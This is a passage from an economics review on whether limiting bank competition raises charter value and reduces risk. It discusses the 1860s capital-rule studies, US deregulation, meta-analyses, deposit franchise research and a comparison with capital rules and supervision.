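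A manager who wants a quiet life might also avoid risk, because a failing bank would disrupt that life. So protection could produce banks that are expensive and safe. Corbae and Levine accept that competition makes banks more efficient by one measure, the gap between the rates they charge and the rates they pay, and they find that it encourages innovation and openness. But they conclude from a model fitted to US data that removing barriers to competition makes the banking system more fragile on balance. The model doesn't settle the matter, because its banks compete only for deposits and choose the risk of their loans themselves. It therefore leaves out the response of borrowers that Boyd and de Nicoló thought decisive.

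If managers ignore the owners' long-term interests, giving the owners more to lose has little effect on the loans the bank makes. Corbae and Levine suggest dealing with short-sighted managers directly, for example by changing how banks pay executives and making them invest more of their own wealth in the bank. They also find that a tighter limit on borrowing reduces risk more at a well-governed bank.

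## What happened to bank risk when entry rules changed?

The simplest test of the charter value hypothesis, comparing towns that have many banks with towns that have few, can mislead because the number of banks in a town depends partly on how well they are doing. A growing town attracts new banks, and its borrowers repay because business is good, so competition looks safe. In a declining town, some banks fail and nobody replaces them, so a town can have few banks because its banks made losses. Both patterns could appear even if competition had no effect on risk.

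Counting banks also leaves out potential competitors. The only bank in a town may behave as if it had a rival if someone could easily open another. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) note that studies link concentration to either more or less risk, depending on how they measure concentration and risk. They also report that lifting US entry barriers made banking more concentrated, so a concentrated market may be easy to enter.

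A change in the entry rules avoids some of these problems because it makes entry easier or harder for reasons that may be unrelated to how local banks are doing. Ideally, the rule would affect some towns and not others almost at random. US law in the late nineteenth century came close to this.

### A line at 6,000 people

From the 1860s, the founders of a national bank had to put in at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in one of up to 50,000, and $200,000 anywhere larger. Unlike a modern capital requirement, this minimum was a fixed number of dollars, and once the bank was open, it could borrow as much as depositors would lend it. The rule therefore limited entry without limiting risk. In 1876 the Comptroller of the Currency, Jay Knox, argued that small new banks in large cities weakened the existing ones and made all the banks there less profitable.

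The rule used the population from the latest census and did not apply to banks that were already open. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 people in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, so after the 1880 census, opening a national bank there took twice as much capital as before.

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) used this rule in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. They collected the yearly balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and followed the banks for ten years after each of the 1870, 1880 and 1890 censuses. Their sample includes only towns that had at least one national bank and had been below 6,000 people at the previous census. More than 95 percent of these towns had only one or two national banks.

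One line was fitted to the results for towns just below 6,000 people and another to those for towns just above. The gap between the lines at 6,000 is the estimated effect of the higher requirement. A town with 5,900 people should be much like one with 6,100, apart from what it costs to open a bank. Towns on either side of the cutoff did have similar numbers of banks, growth in population and lending, and access to railways, though those above it were in counties with fewer farms.

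Because existing banks faced the same rules on both sides of the line, any difference in their behaviour should come from differences in the threat of competition. But a new bank above the line needed more capital, so it would also have been larger. Carlson and colleagues concede in a 2019 draft that they cannot fully separate the effect of having fewer rivals from the effect of having larger ones.

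### Fewer new banks and fewer failures

In *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) reran the study. The table gives their reproduction of the published estimates.

| Outcome over the following ten years | Sample average | Effect of the higher requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer |
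| Loan growth at existing banks | 27% | 12 to 15 points lower |
| Existing banks that failed | 4% | 7 to 9 points lower |
| Farm output per person in the county | $63 | $9 to $12 lower |

According to the 2019 draft, about 0.35 new banks opened per town just below the 6,000-person line and 0.1 just above it. This difference is about as large as the average number of new banks per town because the average includes many towns well below 6,000 people, where new banks were rarer. State banks, which did not have to meet the federal requirement, did not make up the difference.

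Existing banks in towns above the line cut back their lending soon after the census results came out, before many rivals could have opened. The difference in loan growth between banks above and below the line was at least as large in towns where no new bank opened. Carlson and colleagues infer that banks below the line were lending heavily to deter newcomers, since a town whose borrowers already have all the credit they want offers little business to a second bank. If so, an entry limit affects existing banks even in places where nobody was about to open a new one.

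The effect on failures matters most for the charter value hypothesis, and its size is the least certain. The published estimate, a fall of 7 to 9 percentage points, is possible only if banks just below the line failed at about twice the average rate. The estimate was about 5 points in the 2019 draft and 6 in a presentation by Carlson and colleagues in December 2020. The whole sample has 3,650 observations and a failure rate of 4 percent, which means about 150 failures. If the rate was the same near the cutoff, one version of the published estimate is based on only about 35 failures, so a few more above the line would have changed it a good deal.

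Banks above the line also appeared less risky on other measures. They were about 8 percentage points less likely to hold a large amount of property taken over from defaulted borrowers. They had more capital relative to their assets, by about 3 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Why would uninsured banks take more risk?

The federal government did not insure deposits in this period, and there was no central bank to lend to banks in trouble. In the models of the 1980s and 1990s, competition leads to gambling because owners can pass their losses to the insurer. If competition made banks riskier even without insurance, some other mechanism must have caused it.

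The bank in the first worked example has 95 of deposits, 5 of capital and a choice between safe loans that pay back 102 and risky ones that pay back 120 or 75. If depositors are uninsured and know that the bank will choose the risky loans, they will want a promise of 115, so that they get 95 back on average. The owners then expect 2.5 from the risky loans and 7 from the safe ones, so they choose the safe ones even if the charter is worthless. They would do better with the risky loans only if depositors didn't notice the risk.

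The national banks near the line also had much more capital than the bank in the example, about a third of their assets. With 34 of capital and 66 of deposits, the bad outcome of 75 would still cover the deposits, and the owners would bear the whole loss. If a national bank failed, the law also made its shareholders liable for up to the book value of their shares on top of that. These owners therefore had little reason to take a gamble with a lower average return.

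But a valuable charter can also discourage risks that pay off on average. Suppose the same bank could make loans that return 150 or 60 with equal chances, an average of 105. Depositors would lose money in the bad case, so they would require a promised repayment of 72. The owners would then expect to receive 39, compared with 36 from the safe loans, and would make the risky loans if they had no charter to lose. But if their charter were worth more than 6, they would turn the loans down, because an even chance of losing it would outweigh the expected gain of 3.

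This fits the results well, because banks with less competition both lent less and failed less often. It also changes the policy implications. When deposits are insured, a valuable charter can prevent loans that lose money on average. Without insurance, it may mostly prevent loans that are profitable but risky. Whether that is good depends on how much a bank failure harms people other than the bank's owners and depositors.

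Charter value is not the only possible explanation. Banks below the line may have failed more often because they earned thinner margins and had less capital, even if their loans were no riskier. They may also have lent to weaker borrowers to keep rivals out, rather than because they had less to lose. Carlson and colleagues favour the charter value explanation, but they did not measure charter values, and their failure rates are consistent with all three explanations.

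The result is harder to reconcile with the argument that competition makes loans safer by reducing what borrowers pay. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's U-shaped relation between competition and bank risk, a new competitor is most likely to make banks safer where there is little competition. Nearly all the towns in this study had only one or two national banks, yet the threat of another still seems to have made the existing banks riskier.

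### Do the results survive other choices?

Calef and colleagues reproduced all the tables exactly, except for one estimate of manufacturing output. They traced the discrepancy to a program that added the town of Fredericksburg to the sample after its first run, so the first estimate used slightly different data from the later ones. They also found that extreme values had been capped in some tables but not in others, which the article didn't mention.

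They then tested other reasonable ways of handling extreme values. When they left out the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, the effect on loan growth fell from around 12 points to about 7 and was no longer statistically significant. When they kept the extreme values without capping them, the effect was slightly larger than in the published version. The lending result depends quite heavily on a few banks that grew or shrank very fast. Those banks may be the ones that responded most to competition, or their extreme values may be errors in old records.

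The effect on entry also depended on how it was estimated. Adding the earlier growth of local farming and manufacturing as controls reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.19 fewer banks, and most of the estimates were no longer significant at the 5 percent level. But the program that selects towns near the cutoff then chose a much narrower range, in one case leaving 142 observations below the cutoff instead of 441, which makes any effect harder to detect. In graphs limited to towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people, the gap in entry at the cutoff changed direction when the fitted lines were allowed to curve, but curves fitted to few towns are unreliable.

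Calef and colleagues conclude that the study is robust, with a few exceptions, which seems fair for the direction of the effects on entry and lending. The estimates for failures are the most important result for the charter value hypothesis, but they tested these least. They reproduced the estimates but did not report any tests with other samples or controls.

### What did the extra safety cost?

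The estimates allow a rough calculation of how much entry and lending the limit prevented for each bank failure it avoided. Among 100 existing banks in towns just above the cutoff, about eight fewer would fail over ten years than if their towns had been just below it. Banks near the cutoff had about $223,000 of loans each, so if their loan growth was 13 percentage points lower, the 100 banks together would have almost $3 million less in loans at the end of the decade. Their towns would also have about 15 fewer new banks. For each failure avoided, there would be about two fewer new banks and $360,000 less in loans, which is more than one and a half times a typical bank's loans.

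Ten years after the census, counties with a town just above the line also had farm output per person about 15 percent lower than the sample average, and about 11 fewer farms per thousand people. After 1880 they had less capital in manufacturing, but their manufacturing output and number of factories were not significantly lower. In the 2019 draft, the effect on manufacturing capital disappeared when the data included the 1870s.

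The estimated loss in farm output seems too large for reduced lending alone to explain. A county with 3,000 farms and 86 farms per thousand people has about 35,000 inhabitants, so a loss of $9 per person is more than $300,000 of output a year. The town's existing banks would have lent about $46,000 less, and having 0.25 fewer new banks on average might have reduced lending by another $54,000. Each dollar of lost lending would have had to reduce farm output by about three dollars a year.

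Part of the gap may have existed before the rule applied. Among towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people, those above the line were already in counties where farms were worth $37 less per person, almost the same as the estimated $39 difference ten years later. But when Calef and colleagues controlled for the earlier level of farm output, the estimated loss grew to about $13 per person. Leaving out extreme values reduced it to between $5 and $7. The evidence that less competition slowed local growth is reasonable, but the 15 percent figure probably overstates the effect.

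Carlson and colleagues describe a trade-off in which lower entry barriers seem to have brought both more credit and more bank failures. A regulator who counted only failures would have seen no drawback to limiting entry.

### When states let outside banks in

Most research on entry rules looks at a later change, the end of the American limits on branching and interstate banking. Jayaratne and Strahan's 1998 paper, *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, is the best-known study to find that lifting these limits made banks safer. After states relaxed their rules, a smaller share of bank loans went bad. They argue that deregulation made takeovers more likely, which pushed managers to choose borrowers more carefully.

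These studies compared states before and after deregulation, so anything else that changed in a state at the same time could have affected the result. If states tended to open their markets as their economies were recovering, bad loans would have fallen even without deregulation. To avoid this problem, Jiang and colleagues compared banks within the same state and year.

States began admitting each other's banks at different times. California, for example, admitted banks from Arizona and five other states in 1987, Idaho in 1988, and Nevada and New Mexico in 1989. Banks are more likely to expand into places near their headquarters, so when California admitted Arizona's banks, banks in southern California faced a bigger threat of entry than those in the north. Jiang and colleagues scored 446 publicly traded bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995, based on which states' banks could enter each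 company's market and how far away those states were.

Greater exposure to competition was associated with more risk on all nine of the study's measures, which were based mainly on share prices. The study reports a 48 percent rise in share-price volatility for a bank that moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure. Because it measured volatility in logarithms, its estimate implies an increase closer to 62 percent. Losses on the worst 5 percent of trading days rose by a similar amount.

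They also found that competition reduced banks' profits and charter values, and led banks to lend more to new customers and earn more from activities other than lending. These findings cover more of the hypothesis than most studies do, since they connect the entry rules to charter value as well as to risk. But they don't show that the fall in charter value caused the rise in risk. New customers are riskier because the bank knows less about them, and a bank may have to look for new customers when rivals take its old ones, whatever its charter is worth.

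Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on risk when they used the simpler measure of earlier studies, which records only whether a state had admitted any outside banks. They take this as evidence that changes in state economies had hidden the effect in earlier work. However, comparing banks within a state shows only whether more exposed banks became riskier than less exposed ones. It would not detect whether deregulation made every bank in the state somewhat safer, for instance by improving management.

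Their method also can't remove the effects of shocks that hit one part of a state harder than another, such as a property slump near a border. Share prices can also be volatile for reasons other than risky loans. For example, a bank close to a newly opened border is a more likely takeover target, and its shares may move sharply on rumours of a bid. Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they tried to allow for a bank's debts by estimating the volatility of its assets, but those estimates also depend on share prices.

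### Competition that removed weak banks

During the Great Depression, states that allowed branching had lower rates of bank failure, yet individual banks with branches were more likely to fail than banks without them. In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener (2005) used data on national banks from the 1920s and 1930s to argue that these findings were compatible because branch banks had increased competition and pushed weak banks out of the market.

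An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a state without branching has 80 sound banks, of which 5 percent fail in a depression, and 20 weak banks, of which 40 percent fail. Twelve of its 100 banks fail. In a second state, competition from five branch banks drove the 20 weak banks to close or sell before the depression. If 10 percent of the branch banks and 5 percent of the 80 sound banks fail, the state loses between four and five of its 85 banks, or about 5 percent. The branch banks are twice as likely to fail as the sound banks, but the failure rate in their state is less than half that in the first.

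In the 2009 version of the study, *Branch Banking as a Device for Discipline*, Carlson and Mitchener found that existing banks facing a large, diversified entrant either left the market or became more efficient, which made them more likely to survive a big shock. The charter value hypothesis is about how a bank behaves when it has less to lose, while this result is mostly about which banks remain. Competition could lead each surviving bank to take a little more risk and still make the system safer if it drove out enough weak banks before a crisis.

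Competition removes weak banks only if regulators let them close promptly. In the 1980s, insolvent savings-and-loans could stay open and attract insured deposits, so competition weakened them without removing them. The charter value hypothesis also depends on regulators being strict about closure.

### What else changed along with entry?

In the nineteenth century, a national bank could have only one office, so the 6,000 rule affected little besides the chance that a new local bank would open. The later reforms let large banks with offices elsewhere into local markets, which changed at least three other things.

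Letting banks enter new markets also let them diversify. Suppose each town has a 10 percent chance of a slump in any year, and a bank that lends in only one town fails if that town has a slump. If the bank instead lends equally in two towns with unconnected economies, and has enough capital to survive a slump in one of them, its chance of failing drops to 1 percent, even though its owners are no more careful. A study that treats the reform only as an increase in competition will wrongly attribute this extra safety to competition. Banks may also use the extra safety to justify more debt or riskier loans.

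Mergers also followed the reforms, and they can make the effect of competition look better or worse than it is. A weak bank that sells to a stronger one disappears without being counted as a failure. The buyer may then have fewer rivals than before, so removing an entry barrier could eventually raise its charter value. Political bargaining over which mergers to allow makes the effect of entry even harder to isolate.

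When one bank buys another, the owners of the acquired bank are paid for its charter, which they would lose if the bank failed, but its managers may lose their jobs. The threat of a takeover can therefore make managers more careful without reducing what the owners would lose in a failure. This is consistent with Jayaratne and Strahan's result.

The studies also define risk differently, as the table shows.

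| Study | Main new competitors | Evidence on risk | Effect of easier entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues | Single-office local banks | Bank failures | Riskier |
| Jayaratne and Strahan | Banks from other places | Bad loans | Safer |
| Jiang and colleagues | Banks from other states | Share prices | Riskier |
| Carlson and Mitchener | Banks with branches | Survival in the Depression | Safer |

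Some of these results may be compatible. In Arping's model, competition can improve a bank's loans but also thin its margins, making the bank more likely to fail. Bad loans could then fall, as Jayaratne and Strahan found, while share prices became more volatile, as Jiang and colleagues found.

Carlson, Correia and Luck's study is the cleanest test of entry alone, and it supports the claim that competition makes banks riskier. But the towns they studied were very different from the modern United States, where deposits are insured and banks lend in many markets. Gan's Texas results, which came from insured institutions, also support the claim for risk-taking, though not for failures. The branching studies are closer to the choice that American legislators faced, because the limits that protected banks' profits until the 1980s also kept them small and tied to one place. Lifting those limits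 took away some of the banks' reasons to be careful, but it also let banks spread their risks and let stronger banks buy weaker ones.

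## What do studies of many banks and countries show?

There are few studies of changes in entry rules, and their results conflict. Economists have published far more studies that compare banks or countries without relying on a change in the law. These comparisons are easier to misread, but there are enough of them to average their results.

### Averaging hundreds of estimates

A meta-analysis collects published results on one question, converts them to a common scale and averages them. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 598 estimates from 31 studies. *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) repeats that analysis and adds 762 estimates from 35 other studies.

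The published estimates are not directly comparable. One study may relate bad loans to the Lerner index, which measures how far a bank's prices exceed its costs, while another relates banking crises to the market share of the five largest banks. Zigraiova and Havranek therefore gave all the estimates the same sign, so that a positive number means more competition goes with more stability. If a study found more bad loans at banks with high mark-ups, it counts as positive, because high mark-ups are a sign of weak competition. They then converted each estimate into a partial correlation coefficient:

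PCC = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and df is roughly the number of observations. The PCC lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely competition and stability move together after allowing for the study's other variables. An estimate with a t of 2, just enough to count as statistically significant, and a df of 1,000 has a PCC of 0.06. By a benchmark based on 22,141 such coefficients from across economics, 0.07 is small, 0.17 medium and 0.33 large.

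| | Zigraiova and Havranek | With the added studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 31 | 66 |
| Estimates | 598 | 1,360 |
| Average PCC, counting every estimate equally | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Average PCC, counting every study equally | −0.012 | −0.009 |
| Average PCC, corrected for publication bias | 0.005 to 0.065 | 0.009 to 0.054 |

The last row allows for the chance that researchers or journals hold back unwelcome results. Imprecise studies produce large estimates in both directions by luck. If those on one side go unpublished, the remaining imprecise studies will lean the other way, and more precise studies should lean less. Zigraiova and Havranek found signs that results favourable to competition were missing. Bandaranayake and colleagues found much weaker signs of this in the larger sample, and none of their corrected averages in the table was statistically significant.

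The near-zero average is therefore robust, but Bandaranayake and colleagues could not confirm most of Zigraiova and Havranek's explanations of why studies differ. They recoded the original 31 studies and matched about 95 percent of the 25,116 values in the data, but confirmed only six of the 13 explanations in those studies and one in the 35 new studies.

The meta-analysis concludes that competition has an "economically negligible" effect on stability, but a partial correlation coefficient can't support that conclusion. It measures how closely competition and stability move together, and doesn't measure how many more banks fail when a market opens. A meta-analysis also can't correct an error that many of its studies share, such as treating a concentrated market as an uncompetitive one.

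### Opposite effects that cancel out

An average effect of zero could mean that competition never affects how risky banks are, or that it makes them safer in some places and riskier in others. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's U-shaped relation, competition makes banks safer where interest rates on loans are high and riskier where they are already low. Studies of the two kinds of market would find opposite effects, and a straight line fitted to all the banks together could be flat.

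Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank competition and stability*, found that the effect of competition on banks' fragility differed greatly between countries. Competition increased fragility more where deposit insurance was more generous and where the law restricted banks' activities more tightly. The charter value hypothesis would predict the result for insurance.

González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, used data on 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks in countries with stricter regulation had less valuable charters and more reason to take risks. This is consistent with the argument for entry limits, because keeping rivals out raises a bank's profits, while barring the bank from profitable business lowers them. Still, a government that does both may give its banks less to lose than it intends. The finding may also arise because countries with shaky banks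 regulate them more strictly.

The effect of charter value may also depend on lenders' legal rights. *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks*, an earlier version of the model in which a profitable bank borrows to make side investments, predicts that valuable franchises encourage more risk where creditors are better protected, because lenders there will finance larger risky investments.

### De Nicolò's rejection of the hypothesis

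The averages above relate competition to stability and leave out charter value. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, tested the link between charter value and risk in a large sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023. Companies with higher charter value, on a standard measure, later had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. Keeley found the opposite, and De Nicolò rejects the hypothesis based on these data.

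DeNicolo and Zotova (2022), in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, had reached a similar result for 1,136 publicly traded banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017, of which 629 were American, 310 European and 197 Asian. They measured risk by distance to insolvency, which is how far the value of a bank's assets stands above the point of insolvency, relative to its usual fluctuations. Their equation was:

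ln DI = a + α₁(ln Q − ln Q\*)⁻ + α₂(ln Q − ln Q\*)⁺ + controls + country-and-year effect

DI is the distance to insolvency and Q is Tobin's q in the previous year. The minus and plus signs mark the negative and positive parts of the difference, so the slope can differ below and above a threshold, Q\*. With the country-and-year effect, each bank is compared with others in the same country and year. If α₂ were −2, a bank with a q of 1.05 would have a distance to insolvency about 9 percent shorter than a similar bank with a q of 1.

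They estimated the threshold at about 1, and above it a higher q predicted more risk. Values above 1 are the ones that matter for the hypothesis, since a q below 1 usually means investors expect losses the bank hasn't yet recorded. The results are therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of bad loans.

The government's guarantee is a more serious problem, because it raises the q of risky banks. This biases the results against Keeley's conclusion and towards De Nicolò's. Using the previous year's q doesn't remove the bias, because a bank that has taken large risks for years had an inflated q the year before too.

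### Where the rents come from

De Nicolò also split the rents into those from pricing power and those from government guarantees, and found that franchise value rose with each. In the 2022 version, DeNicolo and Zotova measured the rent on loans by comparing the rate a bank charges with the rate that would just cover expected losses. Suppose the safe interest rate is 3 percent, 2 percent of borrowers default, and the bank recovers half of those loans. The break-even rate is then (1.03 − 0.02 × 0.5)/0.98, or 4.1 percent. A bank that charges 6 percent and has 60 percent of its assets in loans earns a rent of about $1.15 a year per $100 of assets. The rent on deposits is the safe rate minus the deposit rate, multiplied by the share of deposits in the bank's liabilities.

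Their measure of the guarantee is less convincing. They calculate P, the insurance premium per dollar that a bank should pay given its risk, and define the benefit as (1 − P) times the ratio of liabilities to assets. But a bank that avoids the premium saves P, not 1 − P. In the earlier example of a bank with assets of 103 and debts of 100, doubling asset volatility triples P from about 0.009 to 0.027 but only lowers 1 − P from 0.991 to 0.973. Unless the formula is a mistake in the slides, it mostly measures how much debt a bank has.

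De Nicolò found that higher rents also go with higher operating costs, and called this a trade-off between rents and efficiency. Managers protected from competition may waste money, as in the "quiet life" hypothesis. Or banks may spend more to make their franchises more valuable, since a bank with many branches can keep depositors while paying them less.

De Nicolò calibrated two standard models of a bank to explain why more valuable franchises were associated with more risk. In both models, owners with more to lose have a reason to be careful. In the 2022 version, however, this reason outweighs the gain from exploiting the guarantee only if rents are unrealistically high.

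*Failing Banks* (2025) cites estimates of franchise value from 0 to 20 percent of assets. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, the bank preferred less risk if its prospects were worth more than about 8. If its assets were 110 instead of 103, this threshold would be only 2.6, but if volatility also doubled to 10 percent, it would be about 10. For many plausible banks, the estimates therefore fall both above and below the threshold, and a calibration can support either the conclusion that realistic franchise values discourage risk or the conclusion that they don't.

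DeNicolo and Zotova's second explanation is that what is true of one bank may not be true of an industry. In their model, banks can enter and leave, and pricing power comes at the expense of efficiency. Once the number of banks stops changing, an industry with higher rents or less competition has riskier banks, even though each owner still wants to keep a valuable charter.

### Before and after the 2008 crisis

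A sample from 1995 to 2023 includes a boom, a crisis and a long period of stricter regulation. Atkeson, d'Avernas and colleagues (2018) report in *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks* that the ratio of the market value of banks' equity to its book value was close to one until the 1990s, more than doubled between 1996 and 2007, and fell back to about one after the crisis. If this ratio measured how much banks feared losing their charters, they should have been most careful just before 2008.

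Other economists have attributed the later fall to a loss of franchise value or profitability. But the ratio would also have risen and then fallen if investors had first expected more help from the government and then less. Jones, Miller and Yeager's view that charter values were declining before the crisis depends on an explanation like this, because share prices alone suggest that charter values were rising.

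*Charter value, risk-taking and systemic risk in banking* (Tarazi, Rugemintwari and Bakkar, 2020) compares banks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, before the crisis with banks during and after it. Before the crisis, very large banks and large American and European banks took more risk when their charter values were higher. They also posed more systemic risk, the danger a bank poses to the rest of the financial system. During and after the crisis, banks with higher charter values were safer.

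The result before the crisis came mostly from very large banks and large banks that were growing fast. It fits the model of Martynova and colleagues, in which lenders finance a profitable bank's expansion into riskier investments. It also fits what Furlong and Kwan found among the largest American companies after 1999.

The reversal has at least two possible explanations. Banks may have become more careful to protect their franchises once regulators limited their borrowing. Investors also learned in 2008 which banks had taken large risks, and marked down their shares. The banks that still had a high market value in 2010 were largely those that had avoided the worst losses, so the relation could have changed sign even if no bank had changed its behaviour.

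### What guarantees do to a bank and its rivals

It is hard to test whether guarantees make banks take more risks, because governments tend to rescue banks that are already in trouble. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) addressed this problem by using regional politics in Germany, which affected which banks received help but not, they argue, how risky the banks were. From data on rescues and failures between 1995 and 2006, they estimated that a two-standard-deviation increase in a bank's expectation of a bailout, from low to fairly high, raised its probability of official distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

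*Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* used credit ratings to judge whether investors expected governments to save particular banks in OECD countries. Protected banks did not take more risk unless the state owned them, but their competitors took much more.

This is a charter value effect that the basic model leaves out. A bank with a guarantee can borrow cheaply and bid more aggressively for depositors and borrowers, which cuts its rivals' margins. The rivals then have less to lose and no guarantee of their own. For the protected bank, cheap borrowing adds to the profits it would lose by failing, but the expected rescue makes it less likely to lose anything if it fails. The first effect discourages risk and the second encourages it, which may be why the two studies disagree about protected banks.

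### The value of sleepy depositors

Many depositors keep their money at a bank even when they could earn more elsewhere, so the bank can pay them less than the market interest rate. The bank's deposit franchise is the present value of what it earns this way, minus the cost of serving these depositors. Most of this value would disappear if the bank failed, so it is close to the hypothesis's concept of charter value. Researchers can estimate it from deposit rates and costs, without using share prices.

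In *The deposit franchise value of euro area banks*, a study for the European Central Bank, Pancaro, Passantino and Pietsch (2025) estimated the value of deposit franchises at 88 large banks between 2007 and 2024. They estimated how much each bank's deposit rates follow market rates, subtracted operating expenses and discounted ten years of the resulting profit.

A hypothetical bank shows why interest rates matter so much in this calculation. It always pays depositors 40 percent of the market rate and spends $1.08 a year per $100 of deposits on branches, staff and marketing. The figures below are in dollars per $100 of deposits.

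| Market rate | Earned on deposits | After costs | Value over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | −0.48 | −4.5 |
| 1.8% | 1.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 1.80 | 0.72 | 6.1 |
| 4% | 2.40 | 1.32 | 10.7 |

I set the costs so that the bank breaks even at 1.8 percent because Pancaro and colleagues found that euro-area deposit franchises had positive value when long-term rates were above that level.

 

When interest rates were very low, the deposit franchise was a liability for virtually all of the banks. It was worth more in countries with concentrated banking sectors, such as Greece and Cyprus, than in Germany, France or Austria. It was also worth more at banks with a large market share or low costs. Banks with a more valuable deposit franchise had higher share prices relative to book value. The estimates for the early years are rougher, because cost data begin only in late 2014 and Pancaro and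 colleagues applied them to the years before.

Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal (2025), in *The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy*, tested the suggestion that a valuable deposit franchise may discourage risk-taking. They used the Federal Reserve's confidential records of individual loans from 2015 to 2024. For each bank, they calculated a deposit beta, the share of a change in the central bank's interest rate that the bank passes on to depositors. A bank with a low beta gains more from a rate rise, so its owners should have more to protect afterwards.

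Banks report their own estimate of each borrower's probability of default, so the data show the risk a bank knowingly accepts. Duque Gabriel and colleagues compared loans that different banks made to the same firm in the same quarter, which removes differences in what firms wanted to borrow. They used betas from 1984 to 2014, which recent events could not have affected. After an unexpected rise in interest rates, banks with low betas reduced the risk of their lending significantly more than banks with high betas, and capital did not account for the difference.

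Their model accounts for the direction of the effect but not its size. With the survival function they assume, a bank with no deposit franchise chooses a one-in-three chance of failure, and even a bank with a strong franchise chooses a chance greater than one in nine.

DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024), in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking*, dispute the idea that a bank's franchise gains value when rates rise. Suppose the bank in the table kept its depositors for ever. The 60 percent of the market rate that it keeps would be worth $60 per $100 of deposits at any interest rate, because a higher rate increases the income and the discounting in the same proportion. Its fixed costs become less of a burden as rates rise, which adds to its value. But a bank also earns a fairly fixed margin on its loans, and that margin is worth less when rates are high. If the margin is $1.50 a year, the whole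 franchise falls from $102 at a market rate of 1 percent to $74 at 3 percent. (No real bank keeps its depositors for ever, so both figures are far too high.)

If DeMarzo and colleagues are right, the banks in the loan data became more careful while their franchises as a whole were losing value, so the fall in risk would need another explanation. Banks with low betas tend to hold more long-term securities, which lose value when rates rise, and a bank with such losses may be less willing to lend to risky borrowers. The evidence that loan risk fell is convincing, but the cause is less certain.

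### Does the source of the rent explain the split?

Sticky deposits seem to make banks take fewer risks, while guarantees seem to make banks or their rivals take more. This could explain why studies that use q disagree, since q combines the value of both. In the invented example below, pricing power lowers a bank's chance of failure by one percentage point and a guarantee raises it by four.

| Bank | Rent from pricing power | Value of guarantee | Tobin's q | Chance of failure |
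|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.02 | 2% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1.04 | 7% |
| D | 2 | 4 | 1.06 | 6% |

De Nicolò found that both kinds of rent go with a higher q and that a higher q goes with more failures. These findings don't establish that pricing power makes these banks riskier. Testing that would require comparing risk with each rent separately, but DeNicolo and Zotova's 2022 slides only relate the rents to q and q to risk.

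Tarazi and colleagues found that the relation between charter value and risk changed sign around 2008, which suggests that banks' opportunities to expand matter as well as the source of their profits. If rents from pricing power lead to higher costs, as De Nicolò found, those costs use up some of the profit that would have given owners a reason to be careful.

The rent relevant to entry limits is pricing power, and the best evidence that it restrains risk comes from how large American banks responded to changes in interest rates, not to new competitors. The euro-area estimates also show that limiting entry doesn't guarantee banks a valuable deposit franchise. Pancaro and colleagues say banking has high barriers to entry, yet the deposit franchises of almost all the banks they studied had negative value for years because interest rates were too low.

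## Is limiting entry a better safeguard than capital rules and supervision?

Limiting entry discourages gambling by giving a bank's owners more to lose, but a regulator can also change their decision more directly. In the first worked example, a bank has $100 to lend and chooses between safe loans that pay back $102 and risky ones that pay back $120 or $75 with equal chances. Let c be the capital that the owners put in, V the value of the charter, and q the probability that the regulator takes the charter away if the risky loans fail. The gamble raises the owners' expected profit by 8 − c/2 and costs them, on average, half of q × V. They therefore choose the safe loans if

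q × V + c > 16

If a bank has $5 of capital and the regulator is certain to close it when it fails, the charter must be worth more than $11 to keep the owners from gambling, as before. A dollar of capital deters them as much as a dollar of charter value, but only the charter's effect depends on the regulator's willingness to close failed banks. If the regulator closes them only half the time, the owners of a bank with a $20 charter expect to lose only $10 of it when the bank fails, so they gamble. The bad loans wipe out the capital whatever the regulator does, unless the government refunds the owners.

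Insurance premiums can also remove the temptation to gamble. The insurer expects to lose $10 on the risky loans and nothing on the safe ones. If it charged the gambling bank $10 in advance, the owners would expect $2.50 from the risky loans and $7 from the safe ones. Any extra charge above $5.50 would make the safe loans the better choice for them. But the insurer has to know which kind of loans the bank holds before those loans pay off or fail. If it can't tell, it charges both kinds of bank the same, and gambling still pays $5.50 more.

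| Tool | What it changes in the decision | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry limits | The charter is worth more | Borrowers, depositors and would-be competitors | Customers go to firms outside the rules, or banks become too large to close |
| Deposit-rate ceilings | Margins widen, and a bank can't outbid rivals for money to gamble with | Depositors | Savers leave when market rates rise |
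| Capital requirements | Owners lose more of their own money | Owners, and borrowers if banks lend less | Accounts overstate capital, or its cost reduces charter value |
| Risk-priced premiums | Owners pay for the gamble in advance | Risky banks | The insurer misjudges the risk |
| Prompt closure | Failure reliably costs owners the charter | Owners, and the insurer, which must pay at once | The regulator delays or lacks the money |
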